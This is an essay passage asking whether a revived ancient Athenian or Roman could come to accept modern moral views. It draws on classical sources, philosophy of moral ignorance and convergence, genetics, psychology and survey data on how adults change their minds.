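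Another possibility is that some Romans had no false moral view to correct. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* questions the idea that past atrocities came from mistaken beliefs, and suggests that people may regularly do what they know to be wrong. A Roman like that would agree with modern morals without being taught them, but might still buy a slave if the law allowed it.

### The arena

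A Roman who enjoyed gladiator fights knew what was happening, since he could see men dying in front of him. He also could not easily claim that the city needed the fights, because Rome could have dealt with its criminals without turning their punishment into entertainment.

Scope of concern explains much of the disagreement over the arena. The men who fought there were mostly slaves, prisoners of war and convicts, and free men who volunteered lost much of their legal standing. In one letter, Seneca describes a midday show at which unarmoured convicts killed one another. He imagines a spectator objecting that one of them was a robber and a murderer. Seneca answers that the man may have deserved to die, and asks what the spectator had done to deserve watching it. The spectator's excuse suggests that he would have felt differently if the victim had been someone he respected.

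A Roman audience could also extend its sympathy suddenly. Cicero told a friend that when elephants were killed at Pompey's games in 55 BC, the crowd pitied them and felt that they had some fellowship with human beings. He also mentions men torn apart by animals, but doesn't record the crowd feeling this way about the men.

Some Romans thought gladiator fights were good for the people watching. In *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero acknowledged that some people found the shows cruel, and that perhaps they were, as run in his day. But he thought that when convicts had fought with swords, no sight gave better training against pain and death. If the aim is courage, modern teachers can offer mountain rescue or boxing instead. But a Roman who insists on a real death, because he loves to see a man meet it well, has an ultimate value that these substitutes can't satisfy.

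A critic could still appeal to other things the same people cared about. In the second century AD, when Athenians were considering holding their own gladiator shows, the philosopher Demonax reportedly told them to pull down their altar of Pity first.

### Infants left outdoors

On 17 June 1 BC, a labourer called Hilarion wrote from Alexandria to his pregnant wife, Alis. He asked her to look after their little one and promised to send money as soon as he was paid. He told her to let the new baby live if it was a boy and abandon it outdoors if it was a girl. He also told her not to worry, because he could never forget her.

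The letter, which survives on papyrus, suggests that Hilarion cared about his family. Some of what he lacked was material, including reliable contraception, public support and an agency to take the baby. The historian William Harris, in a 1994 study of exposure in the Roman Empire, lists economic need among the main motives, along with deformity, illegitimacy and bad omens. Parents could also hope that a stranger would pick the child up, as often happened, though the stranger might raise it as a slave. Welfare payments and adoption would remove many of Hilarion's reasons for exposing a baby.

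They would not explain why he wanted to keep a boy. Sons could earn, inherit and support their parents, while a daughter needed a dowry. If he preferred sons only for these reasons, his preference should fade in a society where daughters earn salaries. If he simply thought girls mattered less, the disagreement is about scope of concern and belongs with the one over women's equal standing.

The moral standing of newborns was also in question. A Greek father accepted a child into the household at a ceremony some days after birth, and the child was hardly a member of the family before then. Seneca wrote calmly of drowning weak and deformed newborns, and called it an act of reason rather than anger. He did not think poverty forced people to do it. A teacher would have to argue with people who held such views about which lives count, because a lesson in economics would not be enough.

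Exposure had ancient critics too. The Stoic philosopher Musonius Rufus, who taught in Rome in the first century AD, was particularly angry with rich parents who abandoned later children so that the older ones would inherit more. He saw something wrong with this without knowing any modern medicine. Education would probably work much better on poor parents who abandoned children than on rich ones who did.

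### Honour and revenge

A character in Plato's *Meno* says a good man should manage the city's business, help his friends and harm his enemies. The Athenian would probably agree. Revenge is not on the test list, but his views about it affect how he would treat dissenters, rivals and anyone who insulted him.

Some of the appeal of revenge came from circumstances. Athens had courts but no public prosecutor, so a murder victim's relatives had to bring the case. A family known for leaving wrongs unpunished was not safe. The Athenians had also begun to prefer the courts to private vengeance. Aeschylus's *Eumenides*, which won a prize in 458 BC, ends a cycle of family killings with a jury trial. A revived Athenian might be happy to leave murderers to the police.

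The remaining disagreement is about honour itself. In Sophocles' *Ajax*, the hero humiliates himself in a fit of madness and then decides that a noble man must either live well or die well. He kills himself because he cannot live as the man he has become, and telling him that his reputation might recover would not help. Williams took Ajax as an example of someone whose sense of what he must do comes from his sense of who he is.

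In Plato's *Crito*, set in 399 BC, Socrates argues that one should never return a wrong for a wrong. He adds that few people believe this or ever will, and that those who do and those who don't have no common ground for deliberation. If he was right, even Athenians of the same period differed in their ultimate values, and a modern teacher would find some of them on each side of this disagreement.

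### Whether they could have known better

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether past slaveholders were to blame for not seeing that slavery was wrong. Each side gives a different explanation of what stopped the slaveholders from seeing it.

Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that the usual obstacle was *affected ignorance*, choosing not to know what one can and should know. In her view, no culture can make its members unable to question a practice, because anyone who can negate a sentence can ask whether things might be otherwise. Wieland's *Willful Ignorance* (2016) discusses her examples, including a banker who insists on not knowing how the bank makes its profits and a mother who never asks how her son can afford expensive presents. Wieland proposes that such people avoid a question because the answer would be inconvenient. They may want to carry on as before, protect their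 self-image, or avoid learning something bad about someone they love.

Gideon Rosen thinks many slaveholders were blameless. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), he compares them with a walker who trespasses because he has missed a boundary sign. If the walker was reasonably careful, he is not to blame for his ignorance, and so not for trespassing. Rosen then imagines an ordinary lord in ancient Sumer (a Hittite lord in the 2003 version, *Culpability and Ignorance*). Everyone the lord knows accepts slavery, and he is as thoughtful as anyone could reasonably expect. Only a moral genius would have seen that slavery was wrong. Rosen suggests that Thomas Jefferson has no such excuse, because the case against slavery was well known by his time.

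Each account has trouble explaining some of the evidence. The philosopher Neil Levy objected to Moody-Adams that people can be able to say "a world without slavery is possible" without having a reason to take the idea seriously. Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility*, adds that Aristotle examined the objections to slavery, although he had every incentive not to, and still got it wrong. Benson also describes a man born into slavery in Greece who accepts slavery as more or less legitimate. Benson grants that this man has reasons not to question slavery, since an answer would do him little practical good. But he was raised to think of himself as another person's equipment, and he can hardly see slavery as a custom that people might change. Benson therefore finds it more plausible that the man cannot see the wrong than that he refuses to look.

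Rosen's lord may have had more reason to question slavery than Rosen allows. Biblical Archaeology Society's *Song of Liberation* describes how rulers in Mesopotamia had been issuing edicts that cancelled debts and released people from bondage since the third millennium BC. Scribes in the Hittite capital also copied a poem in which a god demands that the city of Ebla release its captives. In the translation in Biblical Archaeology Society's *The Destruction of Ebla*, a speaker refuses because the captives are the city's cooks, waiters and washers, and asks, "If we release them, who will feed us?" Neither the edicts nor the poem condemned slavery as such, but a Hittite lord could have known that masters were sometimes expected to let people go and that they could refuse out of self-interest.

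The two accounts imply different ways of teaching the lord. If Rosen is right, the lord mainly needs the arguments that nobody gave him, and a patient teacher can supply them. If Moody-Adams is right, he could have worked them out and preferred not to, so the teacher has to deal with his motives. Revival removes one motive, since he no longer has any slaves to lose, but it strengthens another, because admitting that slavery is wrong means admitting what he did to people he knew by name, and perhaps what his father did. Telling him that he was not to blame might make the truth easier to accept, whether or not Rosen is right about blame.

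Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, rejects Rosen's conclusion for a different reason. She argues that people can be blameworthy for wrongs they sincerely believed were permissible, even if they handled their beliefs responsibly, because the wrongs came from caring too little about what matters morally. A lord of this kind might be the hardest to teach, because he would care little about other people's suffering even though he had not avoided the question and could follow every argument.

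Others emphasize social conditions more than the individual. Pleasants (2018), in *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery*, accepts that self-interest keeps people ignorant but thinks the ignorance is often genuine, because social influences largely produce it. Julia Hermann, in *The dynamics of moral progress*, argues against Moody-Adams that moral progress is driven mainly by changes in social and economic conditions and in what people are able to know. On this view, the Athenian might learn more from living without slaves for ten years than from attending seminars for the same period.

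### Good and bad, good and evil

Friedrich Nietzsche argued in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) that ancient values differed fundamentally from modern ones. In his account, ancient aristocrats first called themselves "good", meaning noble, strong, brave and truthful. They then called everyone else "bad", meaning common or low, with more contempt than hatred. The people under their power resented them. These people first called the powerful "evil", and then called themselves "good" for being humble, patient and harmless. Nietzsche thought that Christianity had made this second morality dominant, and that modern ideas of equality came from it.

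The difference is a little like that between judging an athlete and judging a criminal. A man can be bad at wrestling without having wronged anyone. If the Athenian judges whole lives as we judge athletes, he would think a slave has failed at life, much as a wrestler fails by losing, and he would find it odd to call the winner wicked. He could then agree with every fact about Thracians and still see no reason for regret.

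Nietzsche's description weakens this reading somewhat. He says that the same nobles who behaved like beasts of prey among strangers were considerate, loyal and self-controlled with one another. They already had many of the virtues that modern people admire but applied them to a small circle, so that part of the contrast is about scope. His evidence also came largely from the history of words and from aristocrats such as the poet Theognis, who despised ordinary people, so it may not show what the Athenian, an ordinary voter, valued.

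Roman values show a similar mixture. In *Fireside Friday, March 29, 2024 (On Roman Values)*, the historian Bret Devereaux explains that the most important quality in a Roman was *virtus*, a courage and drive that pushed people towards great deeds. The Romans cared more about whether these deeds were great than whether they were good, which fits Nietzsche well. But they also expected people to restrain *virtus* with shame, good faith, fairness and duty to family and gods, and they did not admire great crimes. A Roman who gave fairness a little more weight and glory a little less would still be using Roman values.

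Evidence from other cultures also makes it less likely that past and modern people have completely different values. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologists Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested a theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They studied 60 societies from a standard anthropological sample, which favours well-documented cultures that developed separately. They searched more than 600 ethnographic sources for seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They recorded whether people treated each behaviour as morally good or bad.

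Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire an open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. In that case, people put bravery, one of the seven values, above another of the seven, respect for property.

The researchers did not find all seven values in every society. When a source didn't mention a value, they could not tell whether people lacked it or the ethnographer had never asked about it. Most of the ethnographers were outsiders writing in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The sample did not include classical Athens or ancient Rome. The researchers looked only for cooperative behaviour and whether people approved of it. They did not measure how strongly people held each value or what else they admired.

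The Athenian could in any case honour all seven values and keep his slaves. He looks after his family, fights for his city and repays his friends. He respects his neighbour's property, including his neighbour's slaves, and expects his own slaves to defer to him as their superior. A Londoner who shares these values can still disagree with him about who belongs to the group, who counts as a superior, and what a person may own.

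## Whether past minds differ in a way that blocks change

A Londoner who argues with the Athenian about who counts as a superior, or what a person may own, assumes that the Athenian can change his mind about such things. The thought experiment gives the Athenian a healthy brain, but it is a brain from 400 BC, and he has already lived in Athens for forty years. He might be unable to change his mind because he lacks an ability that modern people inherit, or a habit of thought that they learn at school. His upbringing might also have tied his loyalties too firmly to family and friends, or he might be too old.

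### Genes

Twenty-four centuries is a little over eighty generations. Until recently, most geneticists thought natural selection had changed humans little over a far longer period than that. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, found much more selection than expected. They studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and looked for gene variants that steadily became more or less common in many areas at once. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. But this kind of selection explained only about 2 percent of all the changes in how common variants were, and migration and chance explained much of the rest.

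The strongest individual cases mostly involve immunity and disease, but some results concern behaviour. Geneticists can add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait in people alive today. After allowing for migration, the researchers found that the average polygenic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 of a standard deviation over ten thousand years.

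Most of this change happened before the Athenian was born, and the trend has been about zero for roughly the last 2,000 years. David Reich, whose laboratory did the research, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that selection on this score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate of about two standard deviations per ten thousand years. The Athenian fell asleep 2,400 years ago, so he missed the last four centuries of that period. At Reich's rate, the average score would have risen by about 0.08 of a standard deviation while he slept, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

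Nobody knows what the score measures in an ancient person. Akbari and colleagues warn that the effects of these variants were estimated in industrial societies, and that tests did not exist for most of the period. Reich suspects that the variants influence something broader, such as planning or a willingness to wait, but he calls this speculation. A closely related score, for years of schooling, fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation in Iceland within the last century, even as Icelanders spent more time at school.

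The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, adds that variants occur in different combinations in different populations, so a genetic score based on living people may be a poor guide to ancient ones. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide, reveal or even reverse a gene's effect, so a variant that helps a child in a British classroom might have done nothing for a boy in ancient Athens.

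None of the traits that Akbari and colleagues highlight measures sympathy, fairness or willingness to listen to an argument. Language ability is perhaps the closest thing to a moral capacity that anyone has examined this way, since a revived person would need it to follow his teachers. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports that a score linked to language stayed flat across 3,244 ancient genomes spanning more than 18,000 years, while a score for general cognition rose.

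Moral opinion can also change much faster than genes. In 1972, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the country's main social survey stopped asking, according to *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020). Natural selection could not have caused this change in about one generation.

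On present evidence, genes would neither stop the Athenian from accepting modern moral views nor noticeably slow him down. This is less certain for people from other parts of the world, because researchers have much less ancient DNA from them. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) covered 7,244 people across five world regions and found 31 clear signals of natural selection. Even in Europe, the method that Akbari and colleagues used can miss selection that was weak or changed direction. Nobody has found a relevant genetic difference, though one could still turn up.

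### The Athenian's daughter

Suppose a man from the past is revived with his newborn daughter, and a couple in London adopts her. She learns English, goes to the local school and has friends whose families come from all over the world. By thirty, she would almost certainly think slavery was wrong, as her classmates do. Nobody can test this directly, but children adopted from one continent to another grow up with the language and most of the attitudes of the people who raise them.

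Her case is good evidence that the genes of Greeks in 400 BC don't prevent someone from accepting modern morals, but it shows very little about whether her father would accept them, because she never had his values to give up. Neither of them reached their view of slavery by examining the arguments. If a couple in ancient Athens had adopted a baby from modern London, that child would probably have grown up to buy slaves. The two adoptions show that children tend to absorb the morals around them, good or bad.

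Her father would have to change as an adult. If he moved to London at forty, he could learn enough English to read a newspaper and argue with his neighbours, but he would probably have a Greek accent for the rest of his life. Moral views might be like vocabulary, which people can learn at any age, or more like an accent, which adults usually keep.

### Reasoning about what he has never seen

In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria describes a study he began in the early 1930s in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. The government was pushing farmers into collectives and bringing in machinery, and he wanted to see whether adults' thinking changed along with their way of life. He told people that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears there were.

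Many of the unschooled farmers would not answer. One replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about things he had not seen. Some had trouble even repeating such puzzles. After hearing that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, one person repeated the puzzle as "Precious metals rust. Do precious metals rust or not?"

James Flynn, who documented the large rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, thought these interviews helped explain it. Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* quotes his paraphrase of the interviews, in which he says that people today have no difficulty reasoning about purely hypothetical situations but that "people were not always thus".

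In a 2013 talk, Flynn applied the idea to morality. He recalled asking people of his father's generation how they would feel if they woke up black. They thought it was a stupid question, because nobody had ever woken up black. If the Athenian reacts the same way when his teachers ask him to imagine being a Thracian for sale as a slave, they will be unable to use one of their best arguments.

Critics of this interpretation think the farmers could follow the reasoning but did not accept that they should answer from the puzzle's premises alone. Sylvia Scribner, who gave similar puzzles to Kpelle farmers in Liberia, described a man who would not say whether a certain Mr Smith was a Kpelle. His explanation, that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith but he did not know him, was itself hypothetical reasoning. In a village, it may also be good manners not to make claims about strangers. Luria's farmers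 had a further reason to be careful, since educated visitors were asking them odd questions during collectivisation.

*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005) tested this with two groups of adults, one with no schooling and one with very little. Some of the puzzles were about unknown things, and others contradicted everyday experience. When given only a minimal prompt, both groups relied on what they already knew, much as Luria's farmers had. Both reasoned much better from the premises when they were told to imagine a distant planet. They improved without any further schooling, so they apparently had the ability already and needed a clear sign that they should suppose the premises were true.

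Schooling seems to make the habit come more easily. In Luria's study, people who had taken short courses or become active on the collective farms solved the puzzles readily. They may already have differed from the other farmers, so the courses may not fully explain the result. Scribner and Michael Cole later studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom had learned to read and write a local script without going to school. Schooling affected how people handled such puzzles, but literacy alone had little effect.

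The Athenian would probably need less of this training than Luria's farmers. Speakers in Athenian courts regularly asked jurors to consider what a man would have done if he were guilty. In 415 BC, when the Athenian was about twenty-five, Euripides staged *The Trojan Women*, in which the women of a captured city wait to hear which Greek will own each of them, before an audience that included thousands of slaveholders. A medieval bishop would have studied logic for years. An illiterate Roman farmer might need more training, but a few stories set on a distant planet might be enough to begin with.

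Lacking this habit would therefore slow a revived person down more than stop him. The habit alone also does little to bring anyone to modern moral views. Aristotle wrote the first known system of formal logic and still defended slavery.

### Family and strangers

Even if the Athenian can imagine a stranger's life, he may not feel that he owes the stranger much. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019) that the practice of treating strangers by the same rules as relatives comes partly from European family history. From late antiquity, the Western Church forbade marriage between cousins and other relatives and opposed several other customs that held clans together. They think this broke up clans in western Europe, and that people who could no longer depend on a clan became more independent, less conformist and more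 willing to trust strangers.

To test the idea, the researchers estimated how long each country had been under the Western Church before 1500 and how strong its traditional kinship ties were. They compared these figures with about two dozen psychological measures, including surveys about trust, experiments in which people shared money, and the number of parking tickets that diplomats in New York left unpaid. One question was whether people would lie in court to protect a friend whose careless driving had injured someone. People in countries with longer exposure to the Church and weaker kinship ties tended to be more individualistic and fairer to strangers. They also found related patterns among regions within European countries, and among immigrants' children who had grown up in the same country.

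The Athenian came from a society with strong kinship ties. He could legally marry his cousin, or even his half-sister if they had different mothers. If a man died leaving a daughter but no sons, his nearest male relative had the right to marry her. The Athenian would very likely lie in court for his friend, and he might think less of anyone who wouldn't do the same.

But the theory is disputed. In Persuasion's review of *The WEIRDest People in the World*, a book by Joseph Henrich, one of the researchers, the reviewers used the team's data to calculate that kinship explained about 18 percent of the variation in how much more people trusted insiders than outsiders. They objected that Henrich had not compared his explanation with any reasonable alternative. The causation might also run the other way, if communities adopted the Church's rules because their clans were already losing importance.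 Henrich (2022) defended the theory against critics in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, but no experiment can settle the dispute.

Even if Henrich and his colleagues are right about history, a difference between national averages does not show how one adult would respond to teaching. A less clannish psychology also does not reliably lead to the views on the test list. Portugal, England and the Netherlands had all spent centuries under the Western Church before their merchants shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. Alcidamas rejected natural slavery, though he came from the same world of clans and cousin marriage as the Athenian.

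His upbringing would probably slow him down, mostly by making some arguments seem weak to him. A lecture on the rights of all human beings might not move him. But Greeks recognised *xenia*, a bond of hospitality with a foreigner that could pass from father to son. If the judge from Bulgaria became his guest-friend, he would already understand his obligations to at least one Thracian.

### Whether forty is too old

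People often say that the old don't change their minds and that society changes when they die. Kiley and Vaisey looked for evidence of this in the General Social Survey, which has tracked the opinions and habits of American adults since 1972. Between 2006 and 2014, survey staff interviewed several groups of people three times each over four years. Kiley and Vaisey examined the answers to 183 questions, on subjects from church attendance to race.

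They compared two simple models. In the first, people update their views, and each change becomes the starting point for the next answer. In the second, people have a settled view and only wander around it, perhaps because of something in the news that week. If people are updating, their second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If their views are settled, the first two answers should be equally useful. The researchers combined the two models in one equation for a person's expected third answer:

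E(*y*₃) = *α* + *φβy*₂ + (1 − *φ*)*βy*₁

Here *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ are the three answers, *α* is a constant, and *β* measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The important number is *φ*, the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. It should be 0.5 if views are settled, and it moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

For most items, *φ* was between 0.5 and 0.6. For example, in three interviews, 2,259 people said whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Between the first and second interviews, 257 changed their answer. If they had all been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. So about 18 people, fewer than 1 percent of the total, showed signs of having changed their minds for good.

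For 75 of the 183 items, the researchers found no evidence of lasting change. They did not find it in more than 5 percent of people on any item. Most views on gender, family and race seemed to have settled before age eighteen, when people could first take the survey. On some other questions, including whether most people can be trusted, they found lasting change among adults up to thirty but not among older ones. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a different method on more than 500 items and found even stronger evidence that most views settle before adulthood.

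These results suggest that a man of forty would be unlikely to change his views, but they cover only a few years of ordinary life. Suppose 1 percent of people made a lasting change on some question every two years, and that everyone was equally likely to do so. After the fifty years allowed in the thought experiment, about 22 percent would have changed at least once. This rough calculation doesn't predict the direction of the changes. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six panel studies that had followed people for much longer, and disputes the claim that lasting change is rare after the early years. He was trying to reconcile that claim with other research in which adults' values shifted after major events in their lives.

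Kiley and Vaisey's method can also underestimate change. People sometimes misread a question or tick the wrong box, which makes real changes harder to see. If everybody moved in the same direction by the same amount, the shift would appear in the equation's constant, not in *φ*.

They also found exceptions to the general pattern. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, while the issue was constantly in the news and political leaders were changing their positions. Opinion on legalising marijuana shifted in the same period, but mostly because younger people with different views replaced older ones. On a few questions, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children, older adults changed more than young ones did, possibly because they now had to face the question themselves.

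The Athenian would have to face nearly every question on the test list. He would live without slaves, take instructions from women and see people of several religions on the same street, and almost everyone he met would disagree with him. The Americans in the survey experienced nothing like this, so if adults change their minds when an issue becomes hard to ignore, he should change more than they did. But some Americans may have changed their minds about gay marriage because politicians they trusted had done so, without thinking much about it. The Athenian could likewise hold a new view for the rest of his life without accepting it on reflection.

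Age would probably make him much slower to change his views, and the survey doesn't rule out that it would prevent some people from changing at all on some questions. He may find the equal standing of women the hardest view on the list to accept, because gender was one of the subjects on which most Americans' views had settled by eighteen.

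## Whether knowledge and consistency would bring agreement

Suppose the Athenian is not too old to change, and over fifty years he learns what his teachers know and revises his opinions where they conflict. He might end up agreeing with the Londoner about slavery or with a better-informed case for owning slaves. People who expect agreement usually argue from human psychology, so they don't have to assume that moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

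### The argument for convergence

The argument has three premises:

1. Most of the moral views that people now condemn rest on mistakes about facts or mistakes in reasoning.
2. Education can remove those mistakes.
3. Underneath, people care about enough of the same things that their corrected views will agree.

Together, these premises imply that most people from the past would come to accept most of the test list. The argument allows for exceptions, but it depends on all three premises.

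Much of the ancient evidence fits the claim that bad moral views rest on mistakes. Aristotle defended slavery with a theory about who can reason, and many Greeks could not picture a city without slaves. But some mistakes are self-serving. A man who believes that Thracians are stupid can own a Thracian slave without guilt, and joking about it at dinner shows his friends that he belongs. If he holds the belief for these benefits, he will resist the evidence against it.

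Believing that slavery is acceptable would be much less useful to a revived slaveholder, since his friends are dead and he no longer has slaves. But his new neighbours will like him better if he says slavery is wrong, so he may only replace one convenient belief with another.

Mistaken beliefs can support good moral views too. An ancient Greek might take in a stranger because he believed Zeus protected guests and punished hosts who mistreated them. If he learned that Zeus did not exist, he would lose one of his reasons for being kind to foreigners. The argument therefore works only if mistaken beliefs support bad views more than good ones. Nobody has measured this, but it seems plausible because people look for excuses when they hurt someone and rarely need one to feed a guest.

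The claim that education removes mistakes assumes that people let evidence change their minds. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by David Althaus and colleagues, collects survey results suggesting that many do not. Around 20 percent of people in Western societies do not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. About 30 percent of Americans would stick with their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. More than half of Iranians and more than 90 percent of Pakistanis agree that religion is always right in such conflicts.

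Habryka answered a similar worry in the discussion of *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He thinks that almost nobody with an intact mind would choose to keep a false belief that had major implications for the future, because true beliefs are so useful. This argument is more convincing for some beliefs than for others. The Athenian will soon want the truth about traffic and antibiotics, but he could be wrong about women for fifty years with little harm to himself. People can also be careful about evidence in one area and closed to it in another. Soviet scientists, for example, built nuclear weapons for a government that punished doubts about its ideology.

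The third premise, that people share enough underlying concern, is the hardest to defend. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls the idea that most humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions and gets corrected when they fail, but nothing similar corrects an AI with the wrong goals. Carlsmith asks why this should be any less true of people. If the Athenian thinks Thracians cannot reason, the judge from Bulgaria can surprise him, but no experience has to surprise him if he thinks their pain does not matter.

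Carlsmith also borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines around San Francisco Bay. Several lines share a track through the city and under the bay, so a passenger on that stretch can take any of them, but then they split and end far apart. Similarly, people with different moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad, but they may want very different things if they follow their principles all the way. For example, some utilitarians would fill the universe with happiness, while others who care only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty.

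This is less worrying for the test list than for the fate of the galaxies, because two people can disagree completely about an ideal universe and still agree that parents should not leave babies outdoors. But people learn their moral systems from the cases they grow up with, and the Athenian grew up in a house with slaves, so he and the Londoner may agree on fewer cases than two Londoners do.

One contributor to the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* is much more optimistic. He expects that extrapolating his own mind would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating everyone's, because he would probably want to take everyone else's wishes into account, and because the universe has so many resources that his selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately. The first reason assumes a concern for others that a slaveholder may lack. The second could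 apply even to a selfish slaveholder, who might happily free his slaves once machines did the work. It would not apply to one who wanted obedience from other people, because wealth could not satisfy that desire unless somebody obeyed him.

### A slaveholder's sum

A small calculation separates what facts can change from what they can't. Suppose a slaveholder's approval of slavery depends on three numbers:

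approval = benefit − (concern × harm)

*Benefit* is how much good he thinks slavery does for him and his city. *Harm* is how much he thinks it hurts the slaves. *Concern* is how much he cares about harm to a slave compared with the same harm to himself, where 1 means equally and 0 means not at all. He approves of slavery if the result is above zero. The numbers below are invented.

At first he thinks that the city would collapse without slaves and that slaves don't mind their lives very much, so benefit is 8 and harm is 4. Then he learns how free economies work and hears from former slaves, so benefit falls to 2 and harm rises to 9. The table compares two men who share these beliefs at each stage but differ in concern.

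| Concern | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 − (0.5 × 4) = +6 | 2 − (0.5 × 9) = −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 8 − (0.1 × 4) = +7.6 | 2 − (0.1 × 9) = +1.1 |

After learning the facts, the first man opposes slavery, while the second still supports it, though less enthusiastically. Before the lessons, a teacher could hardly have told them apart, because both strongly approved of slavery and would have given the same reasons.

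A man turns against slavery when his concern for slaves exceeds the benefit divided by the harm. Before learning, that ratio is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so even someone who cared about slaves as much as himself would approve of slavery. After learning, it is 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22. On these numbers, education could turn most of a city against slavery without making anyone care more about slaves, provided most people started with a concern above 0.22.

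The first man's new view is easily reversed, however. If a labour shortage raised the benefit to 5, his score would be 5 − 4.5 = +0.5, and he would approve of slavery again. He has learned that slavery is a bad bargain, but the view on the test list is that slavery is wrong, and most people who hold that view would not drop it because wages went up.

The sum also treats concern as fixed, but real people's concern can change. The Athenian might care more about Thracians after a year of dinners with the judge. Concern can also be negative, in someone who likes other people to suffer. If a man's concern is −0.5, his score after the lessons is 2 + 4.5 = +6.5, and his approval rises as he hears about more harm.

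### Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a man like this in 1999, while discussing the work of Christine Korsgaard, and called him an *ideally coherent Caligula*, after the Roman emperor. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no factual mistakes, his aims do not conflict, and he has thought everything through, so teachers have no errors to correct.

The examples in Sharon Street's 2009 paper on "ideally coherent eccentrics" include Caligula and John Rawls's man who cares only about counting blades of grass. Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what that person values, so if a perfectly coherent Caligula were possible, he would have reason to torture people. Others could still hate him and stop him, but they could not accuse him of irrationality.

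Korsgaard had argued the opposite in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She thought that people who act for reasons treat their own aims as worth pursuing, which they can do only if they value themselves as beings who choose aims. Since everyone else is also such a being, she concluded, consistency requires them to value others too. If she is right, Caligula has made a mistake, and enough reflection would reveal it to him. Critics dispute the step from valuing oneself to valuing others. Caligula can say that he values his own power of choice because it is his, much as a man can love his own children without loving everyone's.

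Even if Korsgaard's argument persuaded slaveholders, they might not free every slave. It covers beings who can reflect and choose, so an Aristotelian could accept every step and still think it right to own people who cannot deliberate. Korsgaard has tried to extend her view to people and animals who cannot reflect, but that takes further argument.

Street also used the eccentrics against moral realists. There are countless coherent ways of valuing things, she argued, so if moral truth is independent of what anyone values, it would take remarkable luck for ours to be correct. We would be like people holding one ticket in an enormous lottery. *Moral Lottery* (2011) replies that this comparison works only if every possible moral system is about equally likely to be true, which a realist need not accept. Someone can reasonably think it far more likely that torture is bad than that counting grass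 is the purpose of life.

That reply may help a realist stay confident, but a teacher could not use it to persuade Caligula. Realists and anti-realists can agree that the education would leave his views unchanged, but they disagree about whether he would be missing a moral truth.

### Whether consistency can widen concern

Most slaveholders are less coherent than Caligula because they care about some people and ignore others. A teacher can ask them what the difference is between the two groups.

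Abraham Lincoln tested the consistency of arguments for slavery in a private note, probably from 1854. He wrote that if a man may enslave another because his own skin is lighter, then he must be the slave of the first person he meets whose skin is lighter than his. Lincoln made the same argument about intelligence. Aristotle could have replied that his theory sets a minimum for being free and does not rank people above it, but a slaveholder who justifies slavery by being stronger or cleverer would find the argument harder to answer.

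The Athenian has already experienced something similar. In 405 BC, when he was about thirty-five, news arrived that Sparta had destroyed the Athenian fleet. The historian Xenophon writes that nobody slept that night. The Athenians expected to suffer what they had done to the people of Melos and other small cities, where they had killed men and sold women and children into slavery. Xenophon adds that they thought they had treated those cities unjustly. Some of Sparta's allies wanted Athens destroyed, but the Spartans refused to enslave a city that had once helped save Greece.

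Fear for their own families led Athenians to see a wrong they had done to others. But the victims Xenophon names were Greeks, and there is no sign that any Athenian freed a Thracian slave as a result. A teacher would have to extend the same reasoning to non-Greeks.

R. M. Hare tried to show why people must take that step. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that anyone who calls an act right has to accept it in every similar case, including one where they are the victim. Hare imagined a Nazi who learns that he and his wife are the children of Jews. Most Nazis would not then ask to go to Buchenwald with their families, so they would have to stop saying that Jews ought to go there. But a Nazi who cared more about the Nazi ideal than his own life might agree to go. Hare called such a person a *fanatic* and admitted that the argument could not persuade him.

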